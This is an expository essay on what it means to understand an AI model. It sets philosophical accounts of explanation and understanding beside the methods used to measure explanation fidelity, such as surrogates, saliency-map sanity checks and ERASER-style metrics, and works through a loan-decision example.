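# What it means to understand an AI model: the philosophical answers and the tests they imply

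## The question, and the distinctions it needs

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs, together with the internal computation that carries it out. Its details come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. In a neural network, the computation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples well enough.

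Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, produce explanations of AI models, which are descriptions meant to help a person or a program understand a model's output, behaviour or workings. One common kind scores each input feature for its contribution to an output. Another replaces the model with a simpler one that imitates it. Most people in the field would say that the goal is understanding, but they disagree about what understanding is, and each view implies a different test of whether an explanation has worked. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, Beisbart and Räz (2022) repeat a complaint by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that few authors say precisely what interpretability is. They propose to define it through understanding and to draw on philosophers' work on that concept.

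The developers of a network can print every weight and rerun every step, yet they themselves complain that they do not understand the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan quotes Joel Dudley, one of the makers of Deep Patient, a network that predicts disease from medical records: "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". On Sullivan's reading, Dudley's team knew enough about training to build and improve the network, but could not say how the finished network weighed one piece of a patient's record against another.

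Having a model's weights is not enough to understand it, for two reasons. First, the computation has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys called epistemic opacity. Second, as Beisbart and Räz point out, scientists who know all the parameters still cannot easily match the activity of the units to features they recognise in the data. Someone patient enough to check every multiplication might still have no idea what any unit responds to.

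Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose view Beisbart and Räz discuss, hold that a network already has a causal explanation, since one can treat it as a web of causes running from input to output. They think people lack a second explanation that makes the first easier to grasp. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction stipulative. In their view, people who work on interpretability want to understand the model, not to clarify an explanation they already have. The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about whether a complete description that nobody can use explains anything.

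### A loan example

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans. The network refuses applicants whose postcode is on a certain list and accepts everyone else. Of the 100 applicants in the bank's file, 95 have either a low income and a listed postcode or a higher income and an unlisted one. The other five have either a low income and an unlisted postcode or a higher income and a listed one.

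Three people offer explanations of the network. Explanation A is that it refuses people with low incomes. Explanation B is that it refuses people from certain postcodes, with the postcodes listed. Explanation C is a printout of every weight.

### What there is to understand

We can't judge A, B and C until we say what the explanation is for. A refused applicant asks why the network turned them down, which is a question about one output. A regulator is more likely to ask whom the network would accept and refuse across all the applications it might receive. Computer scientists call explanations of a single output local and explanations of the whole behaviour global, and a correct local explanation may not apply to other applicants.

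An engineer may want to know about a network's internal computation. One network could match the postcode against something like a stored list, while another does some arithmetic on the postcode's digits that happens to pick out the same places. Both would refuse exactly the same people, so the engineer could not work out which method a network uses from a full account of whom it refuses.

We can also try to understand the training, and ask why this procedure, on this data, produced a network that sorts people by postcode. Beisbart and Räz note that humans cannot follow the computations of the training phase any better than those of the finished network, and that even computer scientists often do not know why deep networks (networks with many layers) predict as well as they do. Naftali Tishby and colleagues tried to explain this success in general terms, as a trade-off between predicting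 accurately and compressing the input. Even if such a theory were correct, the bank could not learn from it which postcodes are on the list.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik built a framework on the fact that different people ask these different questions. As Beisbart and Räz summarize it, someone who builds a model typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, while someone subject to its decisions typically asks why it decided as it did. They add that the refused applicant may want a justification more than a scientific explanation, meaning the reasons, if any, that make the refusal acceptable. She could have those reasons without a full account of the network. Beisbart and Räz insist that although people care about different questions, whether an explanation has answered a given question is a matter of objective fact.

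### Understanding why, and understanding a subject

Philosophers also distinguish kinds of understanding. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is so, such as why the network refused a particular applicant, and it requires explanatory information. Objectual understanding is understanding a whole subject or system by grasping how its parts are related. Beisbart and Räz rely for this distinction on a survey by Baumberger, Beisbart and Brun, *What is understanding?*. Oh and Jin (2026) give a definition derived from that survey in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. On this definition, objectual understanding typically requires knowledge of a domain and a grasp of connections among the items in it. The connections may be merely logical or probabilistic, and a person can have some objectual understanding without having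 an actual explanation.

In the loan case, a person can have either kind of understanding without the other. An applicant might learn why the network refused her and know nothing else about it. A bank analyst might know how refusals are distributed across the city, how closely they follow income and how they have shifted since the last round of training, and still be unable to say why the network refused any particular person. The distinction is not sharp, though. Andrés Páez, whom Oh and Jin cite, treats understanding why as a localised form of objectual understanding.

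Beisbart and Räz are drawn to the idea that interpretability is about objectual understanding, because such understanding covers answers to many sorts of question, including explanatory ones. This fits the variety of things people ask about models. But objectual understanding comes in degrees, and the lowest are easy to reach, so the claim that an explanation gives "some understanding" may commit its author to very little.

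Both kinds differ from the feeling of having understood. Beisbart and Räz cite work by the philosopher J. D. Trout on how strongly hindsight and overconfidence shape that feeling. They suggest looking instead at what a person can do, for example whether she can correctly infer what would have happened if things had been different.

### Understanding a model, and understanding the world with it

Scientists often train a network so that they can learn about something else, such as a disease, a protein or an economy. Sullivan distinguishes this use of a model from understanding the model itself. Her example is much simpler than any neural network. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a checkerboard. A counter moves to the nearest free square whenever more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated once every counter stays put.

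The rule is enough to explain how the simulation works. The board also shows one way segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation of why real cities are segregated also needs evidence that people in those cities move because of such preferences. Sullivan notes that some limited evidence of this arrived only years after the model. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

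She argues that link uncertainty limits what scientists can understand with a neural network much more than the model's opacity does. She supports this by comparing three networks that she considers equally opaque.

- One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white skin in its training data.
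- Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 medical conditions. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, so that having had the test says little about a patient. To Sullivan this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests and not the diseases themselves.
- The last network, given photographs of a gay and a straight person, guesses which is which, with a score of 91% for men and 83% for women when it has five pictures of each. Its makers offered it as support for a hormonal theory of sexual orientation. But it also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating profiles, and Sullivan judges that other evidence speaks against the theory.

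The comparison makes a good case that the link matters, but a weaker one that opacity doesn't, since opacity was high in all three cases. Sullivan argues separately that opacity can be harmless. A climate scientist whose program computes factorials need not know which of two standard methods it uses, and much of what is hidden in a neural network may matter just as little. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the climate scientist knows which function the program computes, while with a trained network that is often in doubt. Sullivan grants that a model would explain little if we knew only its inputs and outputs, but she thinks we know more than that about neural networks, from their training and from indirect checks. One check she lists is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Such a map can show that a network relies on the snow in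 the background to tell wolves from dogs, so people sometimes discover that the link is bad by learning about the model.

Oh and Jin distinguish the reliability of a model from the fidelity of an explanation of it. They write *f* for the true relationship in the world, *h* for the model and *g* for the explanation, and arrange them in a chain, *f* ← *h* ← *g*, in which each item approximates the one to its left. Reliability is how well the predictions of *h* match the outcomes that *f* produces. Fidelity, which they and many others also call faithfulness, is how accurately *g* represents *h*. Scientists who explain a reliable model often also make claims about the structure of *f*, meaning its causes or mechanism. Oh and Jin argue that reliability and fidelity together cannot justify such claims, however high both are.

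They support this with three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and the networks did well on held-out images. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right side of an X-ray, and swapping those markers between images confirmed it. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were accurate, but recognizing that the markers were irrelevant to the disease depended on knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look at.

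In the second case, the misleading feature, such as the patient's positioning, occurs with the disease in every population anyone can test. A network that detects the positioning then makes the same predictions as one that detects the disease, and more validation of this sort can't distinguish them. Someone has to create an image that separates the two, for instance by altering a scan so that the disease appears while the positioning stays fixed, which requires already knowing something about the disease.

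The third case removes the misleading feature. Two models match the world on every input, but only one does so through a structure like the world's. Each model can have a perfectly accurate explanation. A scientist who has the first model and believes its explanation is true of the world is right, but only by luck, because she would have had the same grounds for a false belief if she had the other model. Oh and Jin argue that she couldn't avoid this by building known causal structure into the model beforehand, since she would then get back the structure she had put in.

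Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can see how the process works. Juan Durán (2025) defends a view of this kind for algorithms, including machine learning, under the name computational reliabilism, and contrasts it with the demand that algorithms be transparent. A reliabilist could therefore object that a model need not share the world's structure to justify our beliefs. Oh and Jin accept this objection for predictions but reject it for claims about mechanism. If a bank's network had a long record of forecasting defaults correctly, the bank could be justified in believing its next forecast without knowing how the network produced it. But the same record would not show that living at a listed postcode causes anyone to default.

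That seems right. Oh and Jin still allow that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses and give some objectual understanding of the world, provided that independent theory or evidence backs it up. They leave open what counts as good backing. Their argument also doesn't count against explanations of models as such. An accurate explanation of the bank's network is about the network, which is not a defect for someone who wants to understand it.

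The question of what it takes to understand a model has four main answers. The first is that a person understands a model when she knows a correct explanation of it. The second is that she must know the mechanism inside it. The third, from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, is that understanding depends on having a theory that its users have the skills to work with. The fourth is that understanding is an ability, such as predicting what the model will do, finding its faults or repairing it.

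## Understanding as knowing a correct explanation

Understanding had almost no role in Carl Hempel's account of scientific explanation, which dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century. Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological effect that explanations often have on people, and he wanted an account that did not depend on anyone's psychology. For him, an explanation is an argument. In the loan example, the argument might be that the network refuses everyone with a listed postcode and this applicant has a listed postcode, so the network refused her.

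In *No Understanding without Explanation*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2013) separates two requirements in Hempel's account. The logical requirement is that the event follows by deduction from premises that include a law. The empirical requirement is that the premises are true. Explanation A, on which the network refuses people with low incomes, can meet the logical requirement. If the network refuses everyone with a low income, and the applicant has a low income, it follows that the network refused her. The generalisation about one bank's network is hardly a law of nature, but it serves as the law in this deduction. But A fails the empirical requirement, because the network doesn't refuse everyone with a low income.

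An account like Hempel's lets us judge whether an explanation is correct, but it doesn't cover what a person gains by having one. Michael Friedman made this complaint in 1974 and, as *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* recounts, challenged philosophers to show how explanations can give us understanding.

### What an explanation gives us

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, compares five views of what this gain might be. (He and the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton are different people.)

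- Reason: we understand why something happened when we have a good reason to believe that it did. Peter Lipton traces this view to Hempel.
- Familiarity: we understand something strange when we can relate it to things we already know well.
- Unification: we understand something when we see how it fits into a pattern with other things.
- Necessity: we understand something when we see that it had to happen.
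- Causation: we understand something when we have information about its causes.

He tests them against three features of explanation that he considers fairly uncontroversial. One is that people can know that something is so without understanding why, as most of us know that the sky is blue. Another is that an explanation can work even if it has not itself been explained. For example, the same side of the moon always faces the earth because the moon spins once in the time it takes to orbit the earth. That is a good explanation even for someone who doesn't know why the two periods match.

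Finally, some good explanations are self-evidencing, which means that what they explain is an essential part of our evidence for them. A galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light has shifted towards red, and the red shift may be an essential part of an astronomer's evidence for this movement. Peter Lipton sets out the results as follows.

| View of understanding | Separates knowing that from understanding why | Lets an unexplained fact explain | Allows self-evidencing explanations |
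|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | No | No | No |
| Familiarity | Yes | No | No |
| Unification | Yes | Maybe | Yes |
| Necessity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reason view does worst. If a trustworthy computer adviser tells you that your hard disk is badly fragmented, you have an excellent reason to believe it but no idea why it happened. Also, on this view the galaxy's recession has to be our reason for believing in the red shift, so the red shift can't be our reason for believing in the recession. Some of the other verdicts are firmer in the table than in Peter Lipton's discussion. For example, he says that the necessity view fails only if a fact must itself be necessary to make another fact necessary, or if we must already know that it is necessary.

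The causal view passes all three tests. In the loan example, a bank analyst can know that the network refused someone without knowing the cause. She can also know that the postcode caused the refusal without knowing why training produced a network that uses postcodes. And she may have discovered the cause by studying the refusals themselves. But a self-evidencing explanation can still be false. If she had looked only at the 95 applicants whose income and postcode go together, their refusals would have supported explanation A just as strongly as explanation B, that the postcode determines the decision.

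Peter Lipton prefers the causal view but admits that it has difficulties. Philosophers have no agreed account of causation. Some explanations aren't causal. For example, if we throw a bundle of spinning sticks into the air and freeze the scene, more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal. And most causes of an event don't explain it in a given context. In Lipton's example, the Big Bang is one of the causes of a student's late essay, but it doesn't explain why the essay is late.

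To deal with this last difficulty, he tentatively suggests that causes explain when they make a difference. Which causes make a difference depends on the contrast we have in mind. Suppose Smith has paresis, a partial paralysis that syphilis can cause, and Jones and Doe do not. If Doe also had syphilis but Jones never did, Smith's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Jones doesn't, but not why he has it and Doe doesn't. Similarly, an applicant's postcode explains why the network refused her and accepted a colleague from an unlisted postcode, but not why it treated her differently from someone in her own street, if that ever happened.

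How an explanation describes the cause also matters. If decayed insulation caused a fire, it doesn't help to be told that the cause was the event on page 17 of the accident report, even if page 17 describes the insulation. Explanation C, the printout of every weight, has the same problem. It covers everything in the network that helped produce the refusal, but a reader can't tell from it which feature of the applicant made the difference.

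### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton loosened the connection between understanding and explanation in "Understanding Without Explanation" (2009), a chapter that appeared after his death. He now identified understanding with the knowledge that an explanation provides, which may be knowledge of causes, necessity, possibility or unification. On this view, people might be able to gain understanding without an explanation, by getting that knowledge in some other way. Kareem Khalifa quotes and answers the chapter at length in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*.

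Peter Lipton's examples cover all four kinds of knowledge. Someone who watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may come to see what makes the planets sometimes appear to move backwards, yet be unable to put it into words. An expert user of a complicated machine may also have causal knowledge that they can't put into words. Lipton thinks an explanation has to be explicit, so he concludes that these people understand without having one.

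He illustrates necessity with Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier things fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so acceleration must be independent of mass. The argument shows that this must be so without giving the physical reason.

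To illustrate possibility, Peter Lipton imagines a rigged boxing match in which Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to go down in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out in the fifth with a lucky punch. Someone who knows only about the fix has the wrong explanation, but according to Lipton she has some understanding of why Able won. To illustrate unification, he refers to Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists learn from model solutions to recognize which new problems resemble old ones, often without being able to say how.

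Khalifa accepts that there is some understanding in all these cases, but argues that explanation is the ideal by which we should measure it. His Superior Explanation Thesis is that whenever someone understands something without an explanation, there is a correct and reasonably good explanation that would give her all of that understanding and more if she knew it.

Khalifa argues for the thesis case by case. The boxing fan who knows only about the fix does not know what happened in the fifth round, and someone with a full explanation would know both. Galileo's argument supplies what Khalifa calls critical information, the true belief that a possible explanation is wrong. Anyone who knew the right explanation of how things accelerate would also have to be able to rule out mass, since otherwise she would only have made a lucky guess. Kuhn's scientists see that two problems are alike, but may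 not know the general pattern that makes them alike.

Khalifa's reply to Peter Lipton's orrery example depends on whether an explanation has to be in words. If it does, then someone who can describe what the orrery shows knows more than an observer who understands it but can't describe it, because the first person also knows which words refer to which causes. If it doesn't, then the silent observer has an explanation too, and Khalifa compares her to someone who explains in sign language.

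The thesis is hard to refute partly because Khalifa needs only one explanation, of any length, that includes everything the other person knows and adds something to it. Such an explanation would improve her understanding, which Peter Lipton could accept, but this doesn't show that she understands only because her knowledge resembles an explanation. Khalifa claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

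In a later book, *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa says that one fact correctly explains another only if it makes a difference to the other and meets any further standards the discipline sets. A single fact usually has many correct explanations, and other things being equal, a person understands it better the more completely she grasps these explanations and the relations among them. How much she needs to grasp depends on the context. Khalifa knows that he has to press the pedal to make his car move, which is enough understanding to drive the car but not to repair it. Similarly, explanation B may be enough for a refused applicant, but an engineer who has to change the network would need more.

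### Strevens and Dellsén

Strevens is stricter, and holds what he calls the simple view, that a person understands why something is so if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. He replies that the person with the orrery does grasp an explanation, although she can't state it. He says Galileo's argument gives understanding only if the physical intuitions it relies on are part of the correct explanation, and otherwise gives just an impression of it. The boxing fan, in his view, doesn't understand why the winner won, because her explanation is wrong.

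That last verdict seems right if the question is why the fight ended as it did, but harsh if the question is why the better boxer was never going to win, since the answer to that is that the fight was fixed. The two philosophers may disagree more about which question the fan is trying to answer than about understanding.

Strevens requires an explanation to be correct because of cases like young-earth creationists, who believe that a great flood formed the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may have a detailed causal story and follow every step of it, but he thinks nobody would say they understand how the canyon formed. We can still understand a false theory in the sense of being able to explain things with it. A historian may understand the old theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but it doesn't follow that the chemists who believed the theory understood burning.

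Scientists also explain things with models that contain deliberate falsehoods, such as a gas whose molecules exert no long-range forces on one another. Strevens thinks these explanations can still be correct, because he reads the false assumption as a true claim that those forces make no difference to the behaviour being explained. On this reading, a simplified account of a neural network could be correct as long as the parts it leaves out make no difference to the output in question.

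According to Strevens, grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is correct. A person might learn from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, yet be unable to see how. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes that grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it, and that grasping an explanation means recognising its components and how they fit together.

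In *Beyond Explanation*, Finnur Dellsén gives an account of objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole phenomenon, that does not rely on explanation. In his view, a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on, what depends on it, and what has no such connection with it. "Model" here means a mental representation, not a machine-learning model. The more accurate and comprehensive the representation, the better she understands the phenomenon.

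Dellsén argues that people can improve such a representation without being able to explain more about the phenomenon. Physicists may discover that nothing explains the value of some fundamental constant, and this discovery would improve their understanding of the forces it governs. Niels Bohr improved our understanding of the atom by proposing that its electrons move in fixed orbits. This let him explain the light that atoms emit, but it did not explain the atom itself. The sun and moon look the same size because the sun is about 400 times as wide as the moon and about 400 times as far away. Astronomers learned something when they found that this match is a coincidence.

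Dellsén treats Galileo's argument in the same way, as a discovery that acceleration does not depend on mass. In his later work, Khalifa counts such a discovery as only a step towards understanding, which Dellsén considers a weakness of Khalifa's view. Dellsén agrees that Galileo's argument doesn't explain why things accelerate as they do, but he disputes that such an explanation is all we can understand about them.

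This matters for AI models because auditors often want to know what a model ignores. Suppose an auditor changes the income on hundreds of applications to the bank and the decisions never change. She still can't explain a single refusal, but by Dellsén's standard she understands the network better than before. Her finding is relevant to whether the bank discriminates against the poor, although the network might still refuse more poor people than rich ones, since low incomes and listed postcodes usually go together.

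### Do neural networks already have explanations?

If understanding a model means knowing a correct explanation of it, we need to know whether correct explanations of neural networks exist. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that they exist, and that standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to networks as they do to anything else. They disagree with Andrés Páez, who doubts that traditional explanations of opaque models are possible.

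Erasmus and colleagues use the example of an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network was trained on 41,479 images, and in clinical use it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. They sketch an explanation of it under each of four accounts of explanation.

- On Hempel's deductive account, the premises are the weights, the connections, the values of the pixels and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification of the image follows from them.
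- On Hempel's account of probabilistic explanation, details of the training procedure and the data make it likely that the network's classifications are accurate.
- On Wesley Salmon's causal account, the explanation traces the processes that carry the image through the layers and the signals that pass between the units.
- On more recent accounts of mechanisms, it describes the units and layers, what each does and how they together produce the output.

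All of these explanations remain explanations when the network gets bigger. If an output *x* follows from a law **L** and some facts **E**, it also follows from **E** and a longer list of laws **L**₁, **L**₂, …, **L**ₙ that together entail **L**. The argument is harder to follow, but it is still valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that networks do not become less explainable as they become more complex and more accurate, although we understand the explanations less well.

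So a second, easier explanation is needed, and they use the word "interpretation" for the process of producing it. One way to make an explanation easier is to explain less. The function *h*(*x*) = |*x*| gives the size of a number without its sign, and someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace it with the simpler *f*(*x*) = *x*. Another way is to approximate the network's function with a simpler one, chosen to keep the difference between their outputs as small as possible, measured for instance by the average squared difference.

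The argument is most convincing for Hempel's deductive account. Given explanation C and an applicant's data, anyone with a computer can derive the network's decision, and the derivation is correct. The probabilistic sketch is much less complete because it requires a statistical law connecting a training procedure and dataset with a level of accuracy, and Erasmus and colleagues don't supply one.

The choice of account also matters. Erasmus and colleagues set aside James Woodward's account, on which an explanation must show how the outcome would change if other things changed, partly because they think it brings in standards for how satisfying an explanation is. If we require an explanation to pick out what made a difference, as Peter Lipton and Khalifa do, then giving someone the weights is at best a start. She could find out what made the difference by running the network on altered inputs,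 but she would be using C to look for an explanation.

### The test that follows

On this view, an explanation of a model succeeds if it is correct and the person who receives it comes to know it. These are separate requirements. An analyst who has seen only the 95 typical applicants may have good evidence for explanation A, but A is false, so she doesn't understand the refusals. An applicant who has heard nothing from the bank might guess correctly that it is biased against her part of town, but she doesn't understand the refusals either, because a guess isn't knowledge.

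The bank's engineer, by contrast, can know that every number in explanation C is accurate and still not see how any refusal follows from them, like the person who has only heard that Newton's laws entail Kepler's. By Strevens's standard she does not understand the refusals, even though explanation C is complete. Khalifa would probably say she understands them a little, since he allows some understanding even to students who have learned a correct explanation by rote.

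We could test whether someone knows explanation B by asking her what the network would have done if the applicant had earned more, or had lived elsewhere on the same income. We could also ask how she ruled out explanation A. The best evidence in the bank's file is the five unusual applicants, because A gives the wrong decision for all of them and B gives the right one.

B is clearly correct here because the example stipulates how the network works. Nobody has that information about a real network in advance, so researchers have to compare an explanation with the network's behaviour or its internal computation. They need a measure of how well the two agree, and even when an explanation scores very well, another may fit the same cases.

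## Measuring whether an explanation is true of the model

Fidelity, the accuracy with which an explanation represents a model, is easiest to measure when the explanation can make predictions. A surrogate, for example, is a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, built to imitate and explain a complex one. Researchers run both on the same inputs and count how often they agree. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes an early program, TREPAN, that imitates a neural network with a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of questions. TREPAN labels its examples with the network's answers, generates more examples if it has too few, and picks the questions most likely to raise the tree's fidelity, measured as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer.

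Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write this as a formula. Let *B* be the model, *E* the surrogate, and ℓ a penalty that is 1 when they disagree about an input *x* and 0 when they agree. Then

fidelity(*E*) = 1 − 𝔼ₓ[ℓ(*E*(*x*), *B*(*x*))],

where 𝔼ₓ is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. In the loan example, explanation A, which cites low incomes, has a fidelity of 0.95, and explanation B, which cites postcodes, scores 1. Without the five unusual applicants in the bank's file, both would score 1.

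An average also doesn't show where the disagreements are. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rules from neural networks, therefore also measures fidelity on only the cases the network gets wrong, since people often want an explanation to understand errors. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) simulates admissions officers who use a model's predictions together with explanations whose fidelity averages 85% across men and women. When the gap in fidelity between the two groups was larger, so was the gap in the accuracy of the officers' decisions about them. The simulation depends on guesses about how people react, for instance that an officer with a poor explanation of a wrong prediction still decides correctly 68% of the time.

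Even a surrogate that matches a model's outputs perfectly may use entirely different features, because features can be correlated in the data. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate with a fidelity of 1 can still mislead people about whether to trust the model. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and a surrogate that left out both but included features people expect to matter, such as previous time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the surrogate as when they saw the classifier itself.

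An auditor could expose some of these surrogates by inventing inputs that separate the features. For example, explanation A would fail if she gave the bank's network an applicant with a low income and an unlisted postcode. But if a surrogate agreed with the network on every possible input, comparing their outputs would not reveal whether they worked the same way. One might use the stored list of postcodes while the other used the arithmetic on their digits.

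Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify the premise needed to infer shared reasons from shared outputs. Their Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg report that researchers rely on this assumption, but they don't defend it. If "reasoning process" means the internal computation, the stored list and the arithmetic are a counterexample. If it means only which features the decision depends on, the assumption is safe for models that agree on every possible input, not just on a test set.

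### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's main distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose engineers train a separate program on human-written explanations and attach it to a model. The program will probably write sensible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the model did. The danger is greatest when a reader assumes that a plausible explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but wrong explanation.

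They conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, or by comparing it with the reasons a person would give. A model that makes a mistake may have had bad reasons, and a faithful explanation has to report them. They also reject the performance of users as a measure. In their fictional example, a system highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model at the right times and do better at their task, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. (Whether faithful explanations tend to be useful in practice is a separate question.)

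They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need an explanation. This is too strong, because researchers can build a model so that they know in advance what it relies on, and then check an explanation against that knowledge. The advice against collecting people's ratings still holds, since these researchers would be judging the explanation by how they built the model rather than by how convincing it sounds.

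Work on images had already shown that a convincing explanation can mislead. Researchers often judged saliency maps by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any map should pass if it reflects what a network has learned.

- In the model test, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after.
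- In the data test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a neural network.

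Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, still produced a map with a visible bird after they had randomised many layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original map. Someone who only looked for the bird could have taken the map for a good explanation.

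Researchers later found weaknesses in these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the model test depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects and trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in the same picture, so the right map had to highlight a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version, so its earlier failure may have been due as much to the pictures as to the method.

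The tests nevertheless became common. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both to networks that locate objects in a scene, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the model test to check a new kind of image classifier. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can respond to every change in the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

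Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers mostly show explanation methods to be unfaithful by finding a counterexample. They think one can always be found, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so must be wrong somewhere. Explanation B seems to be an exception, since it gives the right decision for every applicant, but few real networks follow such a short rule. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is instead, and to say for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to use.

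### Three measures and an example

Many explanations can't make predictions the way a surrogate can. An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. A rationale is a selection of features, such as the words in a film review that supposedly made a model call it positive. To test either, researchers usually alter the input and see how the model's output changes.

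DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven text datasets for testing rationales, propose two measures. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer for a text *x*. If *R* is the set of selected words, let *x*ᴿ be the text with only those words left in, and *x*∖*R* the text with those words taken out. Then

sufficiency(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*ᴿ)

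comprehensiveness(*R*) = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*∖*R*).

Sufficiency is how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when it has only the selected words. A low value is good because it means those words are enough to support the answer. Comprehensiveness is how far the confidence falls when those words are removed. A high value is good because it means the rest of the text can't support the answer as well.

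Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure for attributions. Let Φ be the list of attributions and *I* a list of how much someone reduces each feature. Their measure is

infidelity(Φ) = 𝔼ᵢ[(*I*·Φ − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))²].

We multiply each feature's reduction by its attribution and add up the results to get *I*·Φ, the fall in the score that the attributions predict. We then subtract the actual fall, square the difference and average over the changes we choose to make. Lower infidelity means that the attributions predict the effects of these changes more accurately.

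Suppose a model gives every film review a score of 0.1, then adds 0.7 if the review contains word *a* or word *b* (or both), and 0.1 if it contains word *c*. The words *a* and *b* might be "superb" and "wonderful", either of which is enough to show that the reviewer liked the film. A review that contains all three words scores 0.9.

| Selected words | Score with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
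|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *a*, *b* | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If the explanation can contain only one word, *a* does best on sufficiency and *c* does best on comprehensiveness. On its own, *a* brings the score almost to its full value, but removing it changes nothing because *b* is still there. Removing *c* lowers the score slightly. The conflict remains when two words are allowed, since *a* and *c* together do better on sufficiency while *a* and *b* together do better on comprehensiveness. Selecting the whole text does best on both, so the measures are useful only with a limit on length. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues suggest selecting as many words as people typically select for that dataset. They also propose averaging the results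 over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Which attributions have the lower infidelity can depend on how many words we delete at once. Deleting *a* or *b* alone doesn't change the score, and deleting *c* alone lowers it by 0.1. If we test with these single deletions, the attributions (0, 0, 0.1) have an infidelity of 0, and (0.35, 0.35, 0.1) have an infidelity of about 0.08. Deleting all three words together lowers the score by 0.8. If we test with that deletion instead, (0.35, 0.35, 0.1) have an infidelity of 0 because they add up to 0.8, and (0, 0, 0.1) have an infidelity of 0.49.

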